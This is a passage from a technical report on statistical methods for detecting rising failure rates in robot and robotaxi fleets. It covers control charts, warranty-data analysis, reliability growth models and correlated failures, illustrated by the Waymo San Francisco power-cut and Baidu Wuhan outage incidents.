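If the chart gives an alarm when M reaches 500, the average time to a false alarm is at least 500 weeks. Here M reaches that threshold in the same week that the CUSUM gives its alarm.

The method's main advantage is that this bound needs no table or simulation. The baseline also doesn't have to be constant. In the Poisson example, the expected count may vary from week to week, as long as it never exceeds 0.5 given what has happened so far. If the true baseline is higher, the guarantee no longer holds. Shin and colleagues also cover data that don't follow a standard distribution. They illustrate the method with eight seasons of a basketball team's results, assuming only that no game ends with a margin of more than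 80 points.

A chart that guarantees a minimum time between false alarms detects changes with some delay, because the true time between false alarms may be much longer than that minimum. An analyst who knows the baseline distribution well can calculate a tighter threshold for a CUSUM.

### Thousands of charts at once

A failure may become more common at only one site, on one task or in one release. Suppose a fleet has 40 sites, 10 kinds of task and 5 releases in service, which makes 2,000 combinations. If each combination has its own chart with an average run length of 500 weeks, the operator should expect four false alarms a week.

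The simplest way to limit false alarms across many charts is to raise every threshold, which Woodall in 2006 considered the only apparent solution. Rogerson and Yamada monitored 287 census tracts for 303 days and wanted at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, so they set each chart's average run length at 1,695,366 days, or more than 4,600 years. Even so, 58 tracts gave an alarm, because visits across the whole region had risen by more than 10%. A robot operator that gets dozens of alarms from separate sites should first check for a single change that affects them all.

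Requiring that there be almost no false alarms makes the charts slow, and an operator with a capable review team may not need it. An alternative is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, starts with a p-value for each chart, the probability of a score at least that high if nothing had changed. To limit the false discovery rate to 10% over 2,000 charts, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest i for which the i-th value is at most

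i × 0.10 / 2,000

The analyst then reports the first i charts. A chart reported alone needs a p-value of 0.00005 or less, but if twenty charts all have p-values of 0.001 or less, the analyst can report all twenty and expect at most about two false alarms.

This works for a review on a fixed date, but can fail if the operator waits for an alarm. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) gives a simple proof. If nothing ever changes, any set of charts with a finite average run length will still give an alarm eventually, and everything reported at that moment is false. The false discovery rate at the first alarm is therefore 100%, even if that alarm takes 10,000 observations on average.

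One could still get control at every possible stopping time by raising the charts' thresholds over time. However, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) points out that if the change comes late, the threshold may already be so high that detection takes very long. This would be a problem for a fleet that is supposed to work for years.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose a compromise called error over patience, which divides the false discovery rate by the expected length of monitoring. To keep the false discovery rate at or below 10% for any report made after an average of up to 50 weeks, an operator sets α, the limit on this ratio, to 0.10/50, or 0.002. This also guarantees an average of at least 500 weeks before the first false alarm across all the charts.

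To apply the limit, the operator keeps an e-detector for each chart and ranks them from highest to lowest. It reports the top i charts for the largest i at which the i-th value is at least

2,000 / (0.002 × i)

A chart that signals alone must reach a million, but if twenty signal together, each must reach only 50,000. If the failure rate on one chart tripled from 0.5 to 1.5 a week, the chart would take roughly 20 weeks to reach a million. It would take roughly eight weeks to reach 500, the threshold for a chart monitored on its own. The charts don't have to be independent, so the method still works when one bad release affects many sites. But each e-detector must remain valid when the decision to stop uses information from all the charts.

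No correction can make up for a lack of data. The fleet in the previous section had about eight confirmed failures a day, or 57 a week. Each of the 2,000 combinations of site, task and release therefore averages one failure every 35 weeks. If the operator instead keeps one chart for each site, one for each task and one for each release, there are only 55 charts, and the average site has 1.4 failures a week.

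Broader charts can miss a local problem, though. If the failure rate for one combination rose tenfold, the count for its site would rise by only about 18%. Engineers can reasonably use the 55 charts for routine alarms and add narrower ones where they already suspect a weakness, such as a new task at a site with unusual lighting. Zwetsloot and colleagues also advise ranking alarms by how critical the problem is. Reviewers would then check a possible increase in collisions before a clear increase in dropped parcels.

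### Charts on machine-learning systems

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed and Grundy, 2025) reviewed 136 papers on the subject. But much of this monitoring checks for changes in a model's inputs rather than for an increase in confirmed failures.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) tests one common measure of such changes, the population stability index, or PSI. The analyst divides an input, such as image brightness, into bins and compares the share of recent data in each bin with the share in a reference sample. In simulations of 30-day monitoring periods, the PSI gave frequent false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 samples. Chance variation in small batches is probably the reason. With ten bins, 100 new samples and a very large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, close to a common warning level of 0.1. The paper warns that engineers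 who get too many alerts begin to ignore them or switch them off.

*Bootstrapped Control Limits for Score-Based Concept Drift Control Charts* (2025) presents a control chart for detecting changes in the relationship between a model's inputs and the correct outputs. It sets the control limits by repeatedly resampling the training data. In each round, an outer resample represents the uncertainty from training the model on limited data, and inner resamples represent the variation in new data. With the inner resamples alone, the limits would be much too low and cause more false alarms.

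These results do not give a false-alarm rate for robots at work. An operator could estimate one by running a chart on data from past releases and having reviewers check every alarm, including those in quiet periods. Input charts would need a further check, because a change of lighting in a warehouse may trigger an alarm on every camera while the robots still pick parcels as well as before. A policy can also start to fail more often with no change in its inputs, because a new release responds to them differently.

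## Warranty-data methods applied to software releases

A control chart of weekly totals mixes robots that have run a release for months with robots that received it yesterday. Carmakers have a similar problem because cars of every age are on the road at once, so they compare cars at the same age. The robot examples in this section use invented numbers.

### What a warranty database holds

A warranty database contains customers' repair claims and supplementary data such as the number of units made and sold. In *A review on coarse warranty data and analysis*, Shaomin Wu lists the dates an analyst would ideally have for each unit, from manufacture through shipping and sale to failure and claim. Some of these dates are usually missing. *On analysis of incomplete field failure data* (2014) points out that a company selling through retailers generally doesn't know when a unit was sold unless it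 comes back. A unit with no claims may have worked for two years or may still be unsold. Robot operators are better placed because their logs can show when each robot received a release and how much it has done since.

A vintage is a group of units that share a date or version, such as a month's production of cars or, for robots, a software release. Suppose four releases each run on 1,000 robots that do the same amount of work. The failures so far are:

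| Release | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 2 | | 7 |
| C | 4 | 5 | | | 9 |
| D | 5 | | | | 5 |

Release A has the most failures, but it has also been in service longest, so comparing totals is unfair. Comparing each release's first two weeks is fair, and in that period A had five failures and C had nine. These counts are too small to prove that C is worse.

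Most units in a warranty database have not failed yet. Yashchin (2010), in *Computational and Monte-Carlo Aspects of Systems for Monitoring Reliability Data*, gives an example of 120 units from one day's vintage. Six had failed, two had dropped out of observation and 112 were still working. The lifetimes of the 114 units not seen to fail are censored, meaning the analyst knows only that each lasted at least until observation stopped.

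Ignoring censored units can make a product look far worse than it is. Suppose 1,000 robots each work 100 hours, and a robot fails on average once in 1,000 hours. About 95 robots will fail at least once, with the first failure coming after 49 hours on average. An analyst who looked only at those robots would conclude that a robot typically lasts 49 hours. Counting each robot's hours until its first failure, or all 100 hours if it never failed, gives a total of about 95,000 hours. Dividing that total by the 95 first failures gives the correct average of 1,000 hours.

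For a robot fleet, the parts of a warranty database could translate as follows:

| Warranty data | Robot fleet |
|---|---|
| Month of manufacture | Release, hardware batch or site |
| Age or mileage | Encounters of a given kind since the robot received the release |
| Warranty claim | Confirmed failure |
| End of the warranty | Replacement by the next release |

An update therefore censors the record of the old release on every robot that has not yet failed.

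### Failures that nobody has reported yet

Shaomin Wu distinguishes two kinds of reporting delay. Customers may wait before making a claim, as when a driver puts up with a minor oil leak until the warranty is about to expire. The company may then need time, usually less than three months, to check the claim and enter it in the database. Reports of robot failures can have both kinds of delay. A customer may open a box a month after a robot crushed its contents, and the reviewers may take another week to confirm what happened.

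Recent failure counts are therefore too low, and a new release can look safer than it is. An analyst could leave out the last month or two, but those are the months when a new problem would appear. Kalbfleisch, Lawless and Robinson (1991), in *Methods for the Analysis and Prediction of Warranty Claims*, instead correct for the missing reports. In the simplest case,

estimated failures = reports so far / share of reports that should have arrived by now

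Suppose 40% of reports arrive within a month of the failure. If an operator has 8 reports of failures that happened on one day a month ago, the estimated total for that day is 8/0.4, or 20 failures. The estimate is rough because 8 is a small count. The 95% interval for the expected number of failures runs from about 9 to 39.

The same idea works when the failures happened at different times. The analyst multiplies each month's exposure by the share of its reports that should have arrived:

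| Month | Tasks | Share of reports received | Tasks × share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 1 million | 100% | 1.0 million |
| September | 2 million | 80% | 1.6 million |
| October | 3 million | 40% | 1.2 million |
| Total | 6 million | | 3.8 million |

If the operator has 19 reports, the uncorrected rate is 3.2 failures per million tasks and the corrected rate is 5.0. The gap is large because the fleet is growing, so half of its tasks are very recent.

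The analyst also has to estimate the reporting delays. Using every report received so far would make these delays look too short, because recent failures are in the database only if someone reported them quickly. Kalbfleisch and colleagues allow for this by estimating the delays and the claim rate together.

The correction becomes inaccurate if reporting speed changes. Suppose the operator hires more reviewers, and 60% of reports now arrive within a month instead of 40%. Twenty failures will then produce 12 reports in the first month instead of 8. If the formula still uses 40%, it estimates 30 failures, a false increase of 50%. An operator who launches a release and a new review tool in the same week could easily blame the release for such an increase.

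### The hazard rate and the Weibull shape

The hazard rate is the rate at which units of a given age fail, among those that have survived to that age. If 1,000 grippers reach their tenth month of use and 20 fail during it, the hazard rate at that age is about 2% a month. Reliability engineers often describe hazard rates with the Weibull distribution, for which

h(t) = (β/α) × (t/α)^(β−1)

Here t is age, α sets the time scale and β is the shape parameter. If β is below 1, the hazard rate falls with age, as it does when badly assembled units break early. If β is 1, the hazard rate is constant. If β is above 1, the hazard rate rises with age, which usually means wear. With β = 2, a joint twice as old as another is twice as likely to fail in the next hour.

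*Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2021) notes that lifetime data on AI systems come mainly from hardware, while software mainly produces recurrent events, which can happen to the same system repeatedly. A file of weights doesn't wear out, so a policy that fails at one wet crossing in 30,000 should be as likely to fail at its millionth wet crossing as at its first. If the analyst measures age in encounters of one kind, β should therefore be close to 1.

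The shape parameter, β, is still useful for hardware. If failed grasps become more common as the gripper ages, and β is 2, worn grippers are probably part of the problem, even if the policy was in control at every failure. The analyst has to reset a part's age to zero when a gripper is replaced or a lens is cleaned, but not when the software is updated, because an update doesn't undo wear in a joint.

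Heavy use can also wear out hardware disproportionately fast. *A multi-stage risk-adjusted control chart for monitoring and early-warning of products* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2018) estimates from a Chinese carmaker's warranty claims that doubling a car's rate of use divides its time to failure by about 2.3. If robot joints behaved similarly, a robot on double shifts would need new joints after less total work than a robot on single shifts.

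A β below 1 can be misleading, because the hazard rate of a group can fall even if no robot in it becomes more reliable. Suppose half the robots work at difficult sites and fail at a rate of 10% a week, while the other half fail at 1% a week. The hazard rate for first failures starts at 5.5%. After 20 weeks, most of the robots at difficult sites have failed, and the hazard rate among all the robots that have not yet failed, at either kind of site, is 2.3%. An analyst who didn't separate the sites might think that the policy had improved.

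Self-driving test cars provide some evidence on whether robots running the same software have the same failure rate. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) studied disengagements of test cars at Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox. After adjusting for mileage, it found almost no variation between cars of the same company. However, the average Cruise car had only half a disengagement in two years, too few to reveal moderate differences.

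### Early detection from claim counts

*Early Detection of Reliability Problems Using Information From Warranty Databases* (Wu and Meeker, 2002) presents a procedure for finding serious defects before they become widely known at the company. The procedure classifies warranty claims by when the company built and sold each unit and how long the unit has been in use, then checks the counts each month. The paper demonstrates the method on a car warranty database, with graphs showing which part of the data caused an alarm.

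Dong and colleagues build on this work and set their thresholds in three steps:

1. Calculate the number of claims to expect in each period if nothing has changed, from the number of cars in service and the hazard rate at their ages.
2. Divide the permitted probability of a false alarm among the periods, in proportion to the expected claims. Early periods get a small share because they contain little information.
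3. For each period, find the count that a Poisson variable would exceed with only that probability.

The same calculation could work for a new release. Suppose the baseline is one failure per 20,000 encounters with double-parked vans, and the operator accepts at most a 5% chance of a false alarm over the first 140,000 encounters. Because the alarm threshold must be a whole number of failures, the actual chance is about 3%.

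| Encounters in this stage | Expected failures | Failures needed for an alarm | Chance of an alarm by now if the rate has tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 5 | 18% |
| 40,000 | 2 | 7 | 51% |
| 80,000 | 4 | 9 | 92% |

Because the stages are in encounters rather than weeks, the thresholds don't depend on the date when each robot received the update.

Dong and colleagues tested their chart on a real problem, a change of raw material that had raised the claim rate to about 1.2 times its old level. Their chart took 16 weeks to give an alarm, and a CUSUM took 23. The comparison may be unfair to the CUSUM, because a better-designed one might have done as well. In their calculations for a similar problem, both methods had a 5% chance of a false alarm over 40 weeks, but almost all of the CUSUM's risk came by week 10, before the claim rate rose.

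A company can test such a method on its past data by checking how early it would have found problems that are now known. At a panel discussion in Warranty Week's *Warranty Webinar* (2005), David Froning of SAS, which sells warranty analysis software, said that such tests usually showed a gain of three to four months. The gain is hard to judge because Froning gave no figure for false alarms.

### IBM's charts with moving points

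Yashchin describes a control-chart system at IBM's personal computer business in which points could change after they were plotted, unlike those on an ordinary chart. Each point represented a vintage, for example the replacement rate of a part in all the computers shipped on one day. The point changed as some of those computers broke down and others survived. An old vintage could therefore cause an alarm in a week with no new points, so the usual idea of run length no longer applied.

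Yashchin solves this by recalculating the whole chart each time, working through the vintages in order with a weighted CUSUM. Unlike an ordinary CUSUM, it multiplies each vintage's excess over the reference value by the months of service its machines have accumulated, so a vintage with little data has little influence. It can also shrink the running score by up to 30% at each step, which makes the chart better at detecting gradual changes.

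The system then uses the actual months of service to simulate about 2,000 histories in which nothing is wrong, and records the highest score in each. It flags the part if the real chart's highest score is above a threshold that fewer than 1% of the simulated scores exceed.

The oldest vintages have the most service and so get the most weight, which can make the chart slow to react to a problem in the newest ones. For parts still in production, Yashchin adds two tests, one on the recent vintages alone and one on the chart's latest score. IBM did not need these tests for discontinued parts, because it could no longer stop bad units from leaving the factory. A robot operator should probably apply both to every current release, since it can still withdraw the release from robots in the field.

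Yashchin says such a system can easily have 100,000 charts. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of a false flag on each chart every week would produce about 100 false flags a week, many for the same parts as the week before, because most of the data would be the same. Yashchin reports that users found the system useful but gives no figures for how quickly it found real problems.

Points for software releases would stop moving sooner than IBM's did, since a computer sold in June may still be in use three years later. A release's point would stop moving once the release was out of service and the last reports had arrived. Points for hardware batches would keep moving for as long as the robots worked.

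*On dynamically monitoring aggregate warranty claims for early detection of reliability problems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2020) adds a step after the alarm to estimate when the problem most probably began. If the estimate falls just after a release date, the release is an obvious possible cause.

### Sorting the same failures three ways

IBM's system could sort the same failures by different dates, depending on the suspected cause. To look for a supplier's mistake, Yashchin sorts them by the date when the supplier made the part. To look for a problem at the assembly plant, the useful date is when the finished computer shipped. A new version of the operating system reaches both old and new machines, so Yashchin sorts failures by calendar date to find its effects.

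A robot operator could sort failures by camera batch, site and release in the same way. Suppose a fleet has 36 failures in 3 million tasks:

| Sorted by | Group | Tasks | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera batch | Spring | 1.5 million | 17 |
| | Autumn | 1.5 million | 19 |
| Site | North | 1 million | 13 |
| | South | 2 million | 23 |
| Release | Old | 1.5 million | 9 |
| | New | 1.5 million | 27 |

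Only the release makes much difference. If both releases had the same failure rate, failures would split at least as unevenly as 9 to 27 about 0.4% of the time. The operator knows which release each robot was running, so it doesn't have to rely on calendar dates as IBM did. If both releases are in use at the same time, a week of heavy rain affects both and doesn't make the new one look worse.

Sorting failures this way requires records that are rarely public. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) calls for a shared repository that links each failure to the software version and the exposure.

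### Reliability growth and the Crow-AMSAA model

Warranty methods compare vintages with one another. Engineers may also want to know whether a system is becoming more reliable as they keep fixing it. The usual tool is the Crow-AMSAA model, named partly after a US Army analysis agency and described in a military handbook of 1981, according to JMP's *Crow AMSAA* (2026). NHTSA also uses it in defect investigations. In the notation of NIST's *NHPP power law*, the expected number of failures by time t is

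M(t) = a × t^b

and the failure rate at that time is

m(t) = a × b × t^(b−1)

The failure rate falls over time if b is below 1, stays constant if b is 1, and rises if b is above 1. The second formula resembles the Weibull hazard rate, but it describes repeated failures of a system that returns to service after each one. Time can be a fleet's total hours or a count of missions or tasks.

To fit the model to n failures at times t₁, t₂ and so on, observed up to time T, the analyst calculates

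b = n / [ln(T/t₁) + ln(T/t₂) + … + ln(T/tₙ)]

a = n / T^b

Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes 10 million street crossings while engineers keep correcting its maps, and failures occur after 0.2, 0.7, 1.5, 2.6, 4.1, 5.8 and 8.0 million crossings. In a power-law model, the expected number of failures after t million crossings is a × t^b. Dividing 10 by each of the seven failure points and adding the natural logarithms of the results gives 11.47, so b is 7/11.47, or 0.61, and a is 7/10^0.61, or 1.72. The average rate so far is 0.7 failures per million crossings, but the current rate estimated from the model is 0.43.

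The gaps between failures are getting longer, but seven failures are too few to establish a trend. The 95% interval for b runs from 0.25 to 1.14, so the failure rate may not have fallen. The usual estimate of b also tends to be too high in small samples, according to ReliaSoft's *Unbiasing Beta for the Crow-AMSAA (NHPP) Model*. The standard correction multiplies the estimate by (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.52 here.

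Suppose the operator deploys a new release after 10 million crossings, and the robots fail five times in the next 4 million, where the old curve predicted 1.6 failures. The new release's failure rate is 5/4, or 1.25 per million crossings, almost three times the rate before the update. An analyst who fits a single curve to all 12 failures would miss this increase because the fit includes the long record from before the update. That fit gives b = 0.82, which suggests that the robots are still improving, and a current rate of 0.71 per million.

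The model assumes that reliability changes smoothly within a test phase, so a new release should start a new phase. But if the policy doesn't change during that phase, its failure rate per crossing shouldn't either, and b should be close to 1. The analyst can then estimate that rate from only the numbers of failures and crossings. A trend within a release suggests that something other than the weights is changing, such as the maps, the traffic or the state of the sensors.

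Crow-AMSAA and similar models are more useful over many releases. Pan and colleagues treat each update as a repair, and engineers can check its effect by comparing the failure rate before and after. If updates are frequent and each changes the rate only a little, a smooth curve can approximate the failure rate reasonably well.

Even with hundreds of events, analysts can disagree about the trend. Hong and colleagues fitted several growth models to the California disengagements from December 2017 to November 2019 and concluded that the rate per mile had fallen at Waymo, Cruise and Pony AI and stayed constant at Zoox. Pan and colleagues reanalysed the same data by month and found that the rate fell by about 7% a month at Cruise and 14% at Pony AI. They estimated a fall of 2% a month at Waymo, but the monthly counts there varied about twice as much as the Poisson model predicts. After adjusting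 for this, they could not rule out that Waymo's rate had stayed constant.

The choice of model also matters. Among the standard growth models that Hong and colleagues tried, one fitted best for Waymo and Cruise, another for Pony AI and a third for Zoox. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that nobody can choose the right model for a learning system in advance, because too little is known about how such a system's reliability changes with training. The paper therefore checks how well each model predicts later disengagements. A fleet operator could do the same by fitting each model to data from releases up to last month and comparing its forecast with the failures of the next release.

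## Why failures in a robot fleet are neither independent nor stable

Most control charts and warranty calculations rely on the Poisson model, which makes two assumptions about a fleet:

- Failures are independent. Knowing that one robot failed today does not change the probability that another will.
- The rate is stable. While nothing has gone wrong, every mile or encounter carries the same probability of failure.

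Robots that share a policy can easily violate the assumptions that failures are independent and occur at a stable rate. If one delivery robot misjudges a new type of kerb, the others will probably misjudge it too, so one failure makes another more likely. The failure rate also varies with rain, roadworks and crowds.

Much of the apparent dependence between failures comes from a change in a failure rate that all the robots share. In a storm, for example, each robot may fail independently of the others, but with a higher probability than on a dry day. An analyst who leaves rain out of the model will see the failures cluster and may think that one caused another.

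The calculations below use invented numbers unless they name a source.

### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose each of 1,000 robots fails once in 1,000 days. They might fail independently, or they might all fail together on one day in a thousand. The average is one failure a day either way.

| | Independent failures | All robots fail together |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
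| Days without a failure | 37% | 99.9% |
| Worst day in about three years | 5 or 6 failures | 1,000 failures |
| Chance of a first year with no failures | practically zero | 69% |

The operator of the second fleet will probably see no failures in the first year. The rule of three, applied to those 365,000 robot-days, would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about one in 122,000 robot-days, while the true rate is one in 1,000. The bound is too low because running 1,000 robots each day gave the operator no more information than running one, so the year provided only 365 independent observations.

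### Overdispersion and effective sample size

In a Poisson count, the variance equals the mean. Counts whose variance exceeds their mean are overdispersed, and the usual measure of overdispersion is the variance divided by the mean.

Even mild overdispersion can make a chart give far more false alarms. The delivery robots fail six times as often at wet street crossings as at dry ones. If one week in five is wet throughout and the rest are dry, the expected number of failures is 1.5 in a wet week and 0.25 in a dry one, which averages 0.5 per week. The variance is this average plus the variance of the weekly rate, 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the ratio of variance to mean is 1.5. If the rate were steady at 0.5, a chart that signals at four failures a week would give a false alarm about once every 571 weeks. With the varying rate, it gives one about every 76 weeks, and nearly all of them occur in wet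 weeks.

Overdispersion also makes the data less informative. If the ratio is φ, then n failures give about as much information as n/φ independent ones. An operator with 300 independent near misses can measure their rate to within about 11%. If φ is 4, the 300 give only as much information as 75 independent ones, and the margin doubles to about 23%.

A similar formula applies to robots. If ρ is the correlation between two robots' failures on the same day, the effective number of independent robots is

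n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.01, a fleet of 1,000 robots gives as much information about the failure rate as 91 independent robots would, and a fleet of 20,000 gives as much as just over 99. At this correlation, no fleet can give more information than 100 independent robots. A correlation this weak is easy to overlook. If each robot fails on one day in 1,000, then on a day when one fails, any other has a 1.1% chance of failing instead of 0.1%. To learn more about shared failures, the operator needs data from more days, storms and cities, because extra robots on the same streets add very little.

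### The beta factor

Nuclear engineers have studied this problem since the 1970s. A power station has several emergency pumps in case one fails, but a flood, a bad batch of seals or a mistake repeated by one technician can disable them all. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Their simplest model, the beta factor, splits the failure rate λ of each component into two parts:

rate of independent failures = (1 − β)λ

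rate of failures that hit the whole group = βλ

Suppose each of two pumps fails to start once in 1,000 attempts. If they failed independently, both would fail once in a million attempts. If β is 0.1, a fairly typical value for similar hardware, both would fail about once in 10,000 attempts.

For the fleet of 1,000 robots, a β of 1% means that every robot fails on the same day about once in 274 years. This raises the ratio of variance to mean to 11, almost the same effect as a correlation of 0.01. But there is a 99% chance that no such day occurs in the first 1,000 days, and the counts will then look like a Poisson process. A record without such a day is therefore almost no evidence that β is zero.

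The beta factor also assumes that a shared cause disables every unit, which is too simple for robots spread over a city. In other models used in the nuclear industry, shocks arrive at random and each exposed unit then fails with some probability. These models suit a storm or a power cut better, but the probability may change during the shock, as Waymo found in San Francisco.

### The San Francisco power cut

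On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer.

Most of the details come from two documents filed with the state's Public Utilities Commission. One is Waymo's response to the commission's questions (2026). The other is *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also gives the views of the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

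| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first traffic lights go dark. | Waymo |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car out of the way. | SFMTA |
| 3 pm | Waymo starts calling cars back because some of its own buildings have lost power. | Waymo |
| 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal. Replies slow down, and some cars stay at dark intersections. | Waymo |
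| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes. | SFMTA |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service. | Waymo |
| 6 to 8 pm | Reports of problem cars reach their peak. | SFMTA |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that somebody had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. It also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but Waymo's figure counts stops, an average of nearly two per car. Waymo adds that some of these stops were unrelated to dark traffic lights.

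City records contain 42 separate incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. The count is probably low because staff were busy with the emergency. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. First responders moved at least four cars, though Waymo knew of only two.

Waymo and the city also disagree about the afternoon. Waymo reports no notable trouble in the first hours, but the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, told a hearing that problems began "almost immediately", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both could be right, because one badly placed car can delay a fire crew while the fleet's totals look normal.

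The cars coped with most of the dark traffic lights, crossing more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The trouble came from the queue for help, because cars all over the city began to need Waymo's roughly 70 remote assistants at the same time. If 70 assistants each answer one request a minute, cars hardly wait when there are 60 requests a minute. At 80, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait more than four minutes. The policy hasn't changed since noon, but a car's chance of a long stop now depends on how many others have asked for help.

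According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some stopped robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. This is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

In Fortune, Phil Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, described the stoppage as a failure of operational management, apparently not of the cars' software. Waymo had introduced the confirmation rule when it had few cars on the road, and said it was adjusting the rule to its current scale. A company can therefore change its failure rate just by adding cars.

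Waymo has since set up an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic lights, which is in effect a control chart for one specific cause. The company can also notify the whole fleet that a region has lost power, so cars don't need to request help at each light, as a Waymo director explained in Wang's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

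### Wuhan and the Fourth of July

On the evening of March 31, 2026, at least 100 Baidu Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Some passengers reportedly could not get out for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, but Wang Zhen's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* mentions videos of other vehicles hitting the stopped cars.

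The cause is still uncertain. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a rule to stop where they were. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had not published a cause by early September, when cars were running again in some outer districts. If this explanation is right, the rule may have been sensible for a single car with a broken radio but dangerous for a hundred cars on busy ring roads. A draft Chinese standard would require cars to handle a lost connection without remote help.

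In San Francisco, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after the July 4 fireworks, and some ran out of power. Waymo blamed extreme congestion. Many people in the area had also lost phone service. In ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), Koopman pointed out that a car without a connection can't get help, and that a few dozen assistants can't free 100 cars at once. The new alert for dark traffic lights would probably have missed this problem, because the trigger was different even if the bottleneck was the same.

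### Why the failure rate changes

A new release may change the failure rate immediately, and the operator then has to restart the exposure count. The operator knows the date of a release, but other changes are harder to notice, especially drift, a gradual change in the robots' failure rate or in the conditions they meet.

Expansion can raise a fleet's overall failure rate even if the policy stays the same. Suppose a fleet has two failures per million miles in its first city and six in a new one. When the new city accounts for a quarter of the miles, the overall rate has risen from two to three, though neither city's rate has changed. A fleet may also change in several ways at once. In August 2026, California approved a Waymo passenger safety plan that covered both new territory and a new vehicle, the Ojai, according to CPUC's *Advice Letter Status Certificate* (2026).

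Seasons are more predictable, but an operator needs several years of data to estimate their effect, and by the second winter the fleet is running a different policy. If a release goes out in November and the next one replaces it in December, the operator can't tell from the total number of failures whether the release or the weather caused an increase.

People also adapt to robots. If drivers learn that a robotaxi always gives way, they may cut in front of it more often, and hard braking will become more common without any change in the software. People can also change how they report failures. Once residents know which number to call about a stuck robot, complaints may rise even if robots get stuck no more often.

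The policy itself also affects which situations the robots meet. In the San Francisco power cut, stopped cars added to the congestion in which the rest of the fleet had to drive. A better policy can even look worse as a result. Suppose the robots on an old release enter 10,000 roadworks a month:

| | Easy roadworks (0.1% fail) | Hard roadworks (1% fail) | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
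| Old release | 9,000 | 1,000 | 19 | 0.19% |
| New release | 1,000 | 1,000 | 11 | 0.55% |

The new release avoids most of the easy roadworks and is no worse than the old one at driving through easy or hard ones. Failures fall by 42%, but the failure rate per encounter nearly triples because a larger share of the remaining encounters are hard.

Operators also change the mix of conditions their fleets face. Waymo suspended service in six cities in May 2026 after cars drove onto flooded roads, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports that Waymo also reduced its Bay Area fleet before the November storm that flooded San Francisco's streets. The freeway pause that month affected five of Waymo's 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo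 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. These precautions are reasonable, but they remove exposure to the conditions where failures are most likely, so the overall failure rate should fall even if the cars are no better at handling floods or closed lanes.

### What randomness in the policy contributes

Failures bunch together because all the robots share the same weaknesses. A learned policy may also choose its actions partly at random, but this doesn't cause the bunching, since it produces independent errors, the kind that Poisson charts handle best.

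Suppose 100 robots pass each set of roadworks, and they fail on 1% of all passes. The policy may have a small chance of failing at every site, or it may have a blind spot, a type of site where it fails often or always.

| Sites where the policy can fail | Chance of failure per pass there | Average failures per site | Variance / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 1 | 10 |
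| 1 in 50 | 50% | 1 | 50 |
| 1 in 100 | 100% | 1 | 99 |

In the first row, chance alone decides which robots fail, and the counts are almost exactly Poisson. In the last row, the policy is perfectly predictable at any one site, but the operator sees either no failures or a hundred. In the third row, the policy fails only half the time in its blind spot, and the failures are about half as clustered, but their variance is still 50 times the Poisson variance.

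Randomness in a policy makes a single failure harder to reproduce, but it can help with counting failures. If a random policy fails one attempt in ten in a certain situation, the operator will probably see some failures early and can act before the whole fleet has encountered that situation. Randomness can also free a stuck robot, because its second attempt may differ from the first.

Independent errors can still combine into a shared failure if the robots depend on a common resource. On an ordinary day in San Francisco, the cars' occasional requests for confirmation did little harm because they came at different times and staff could answer them. During the power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that the backlog became a shared cause of failure.

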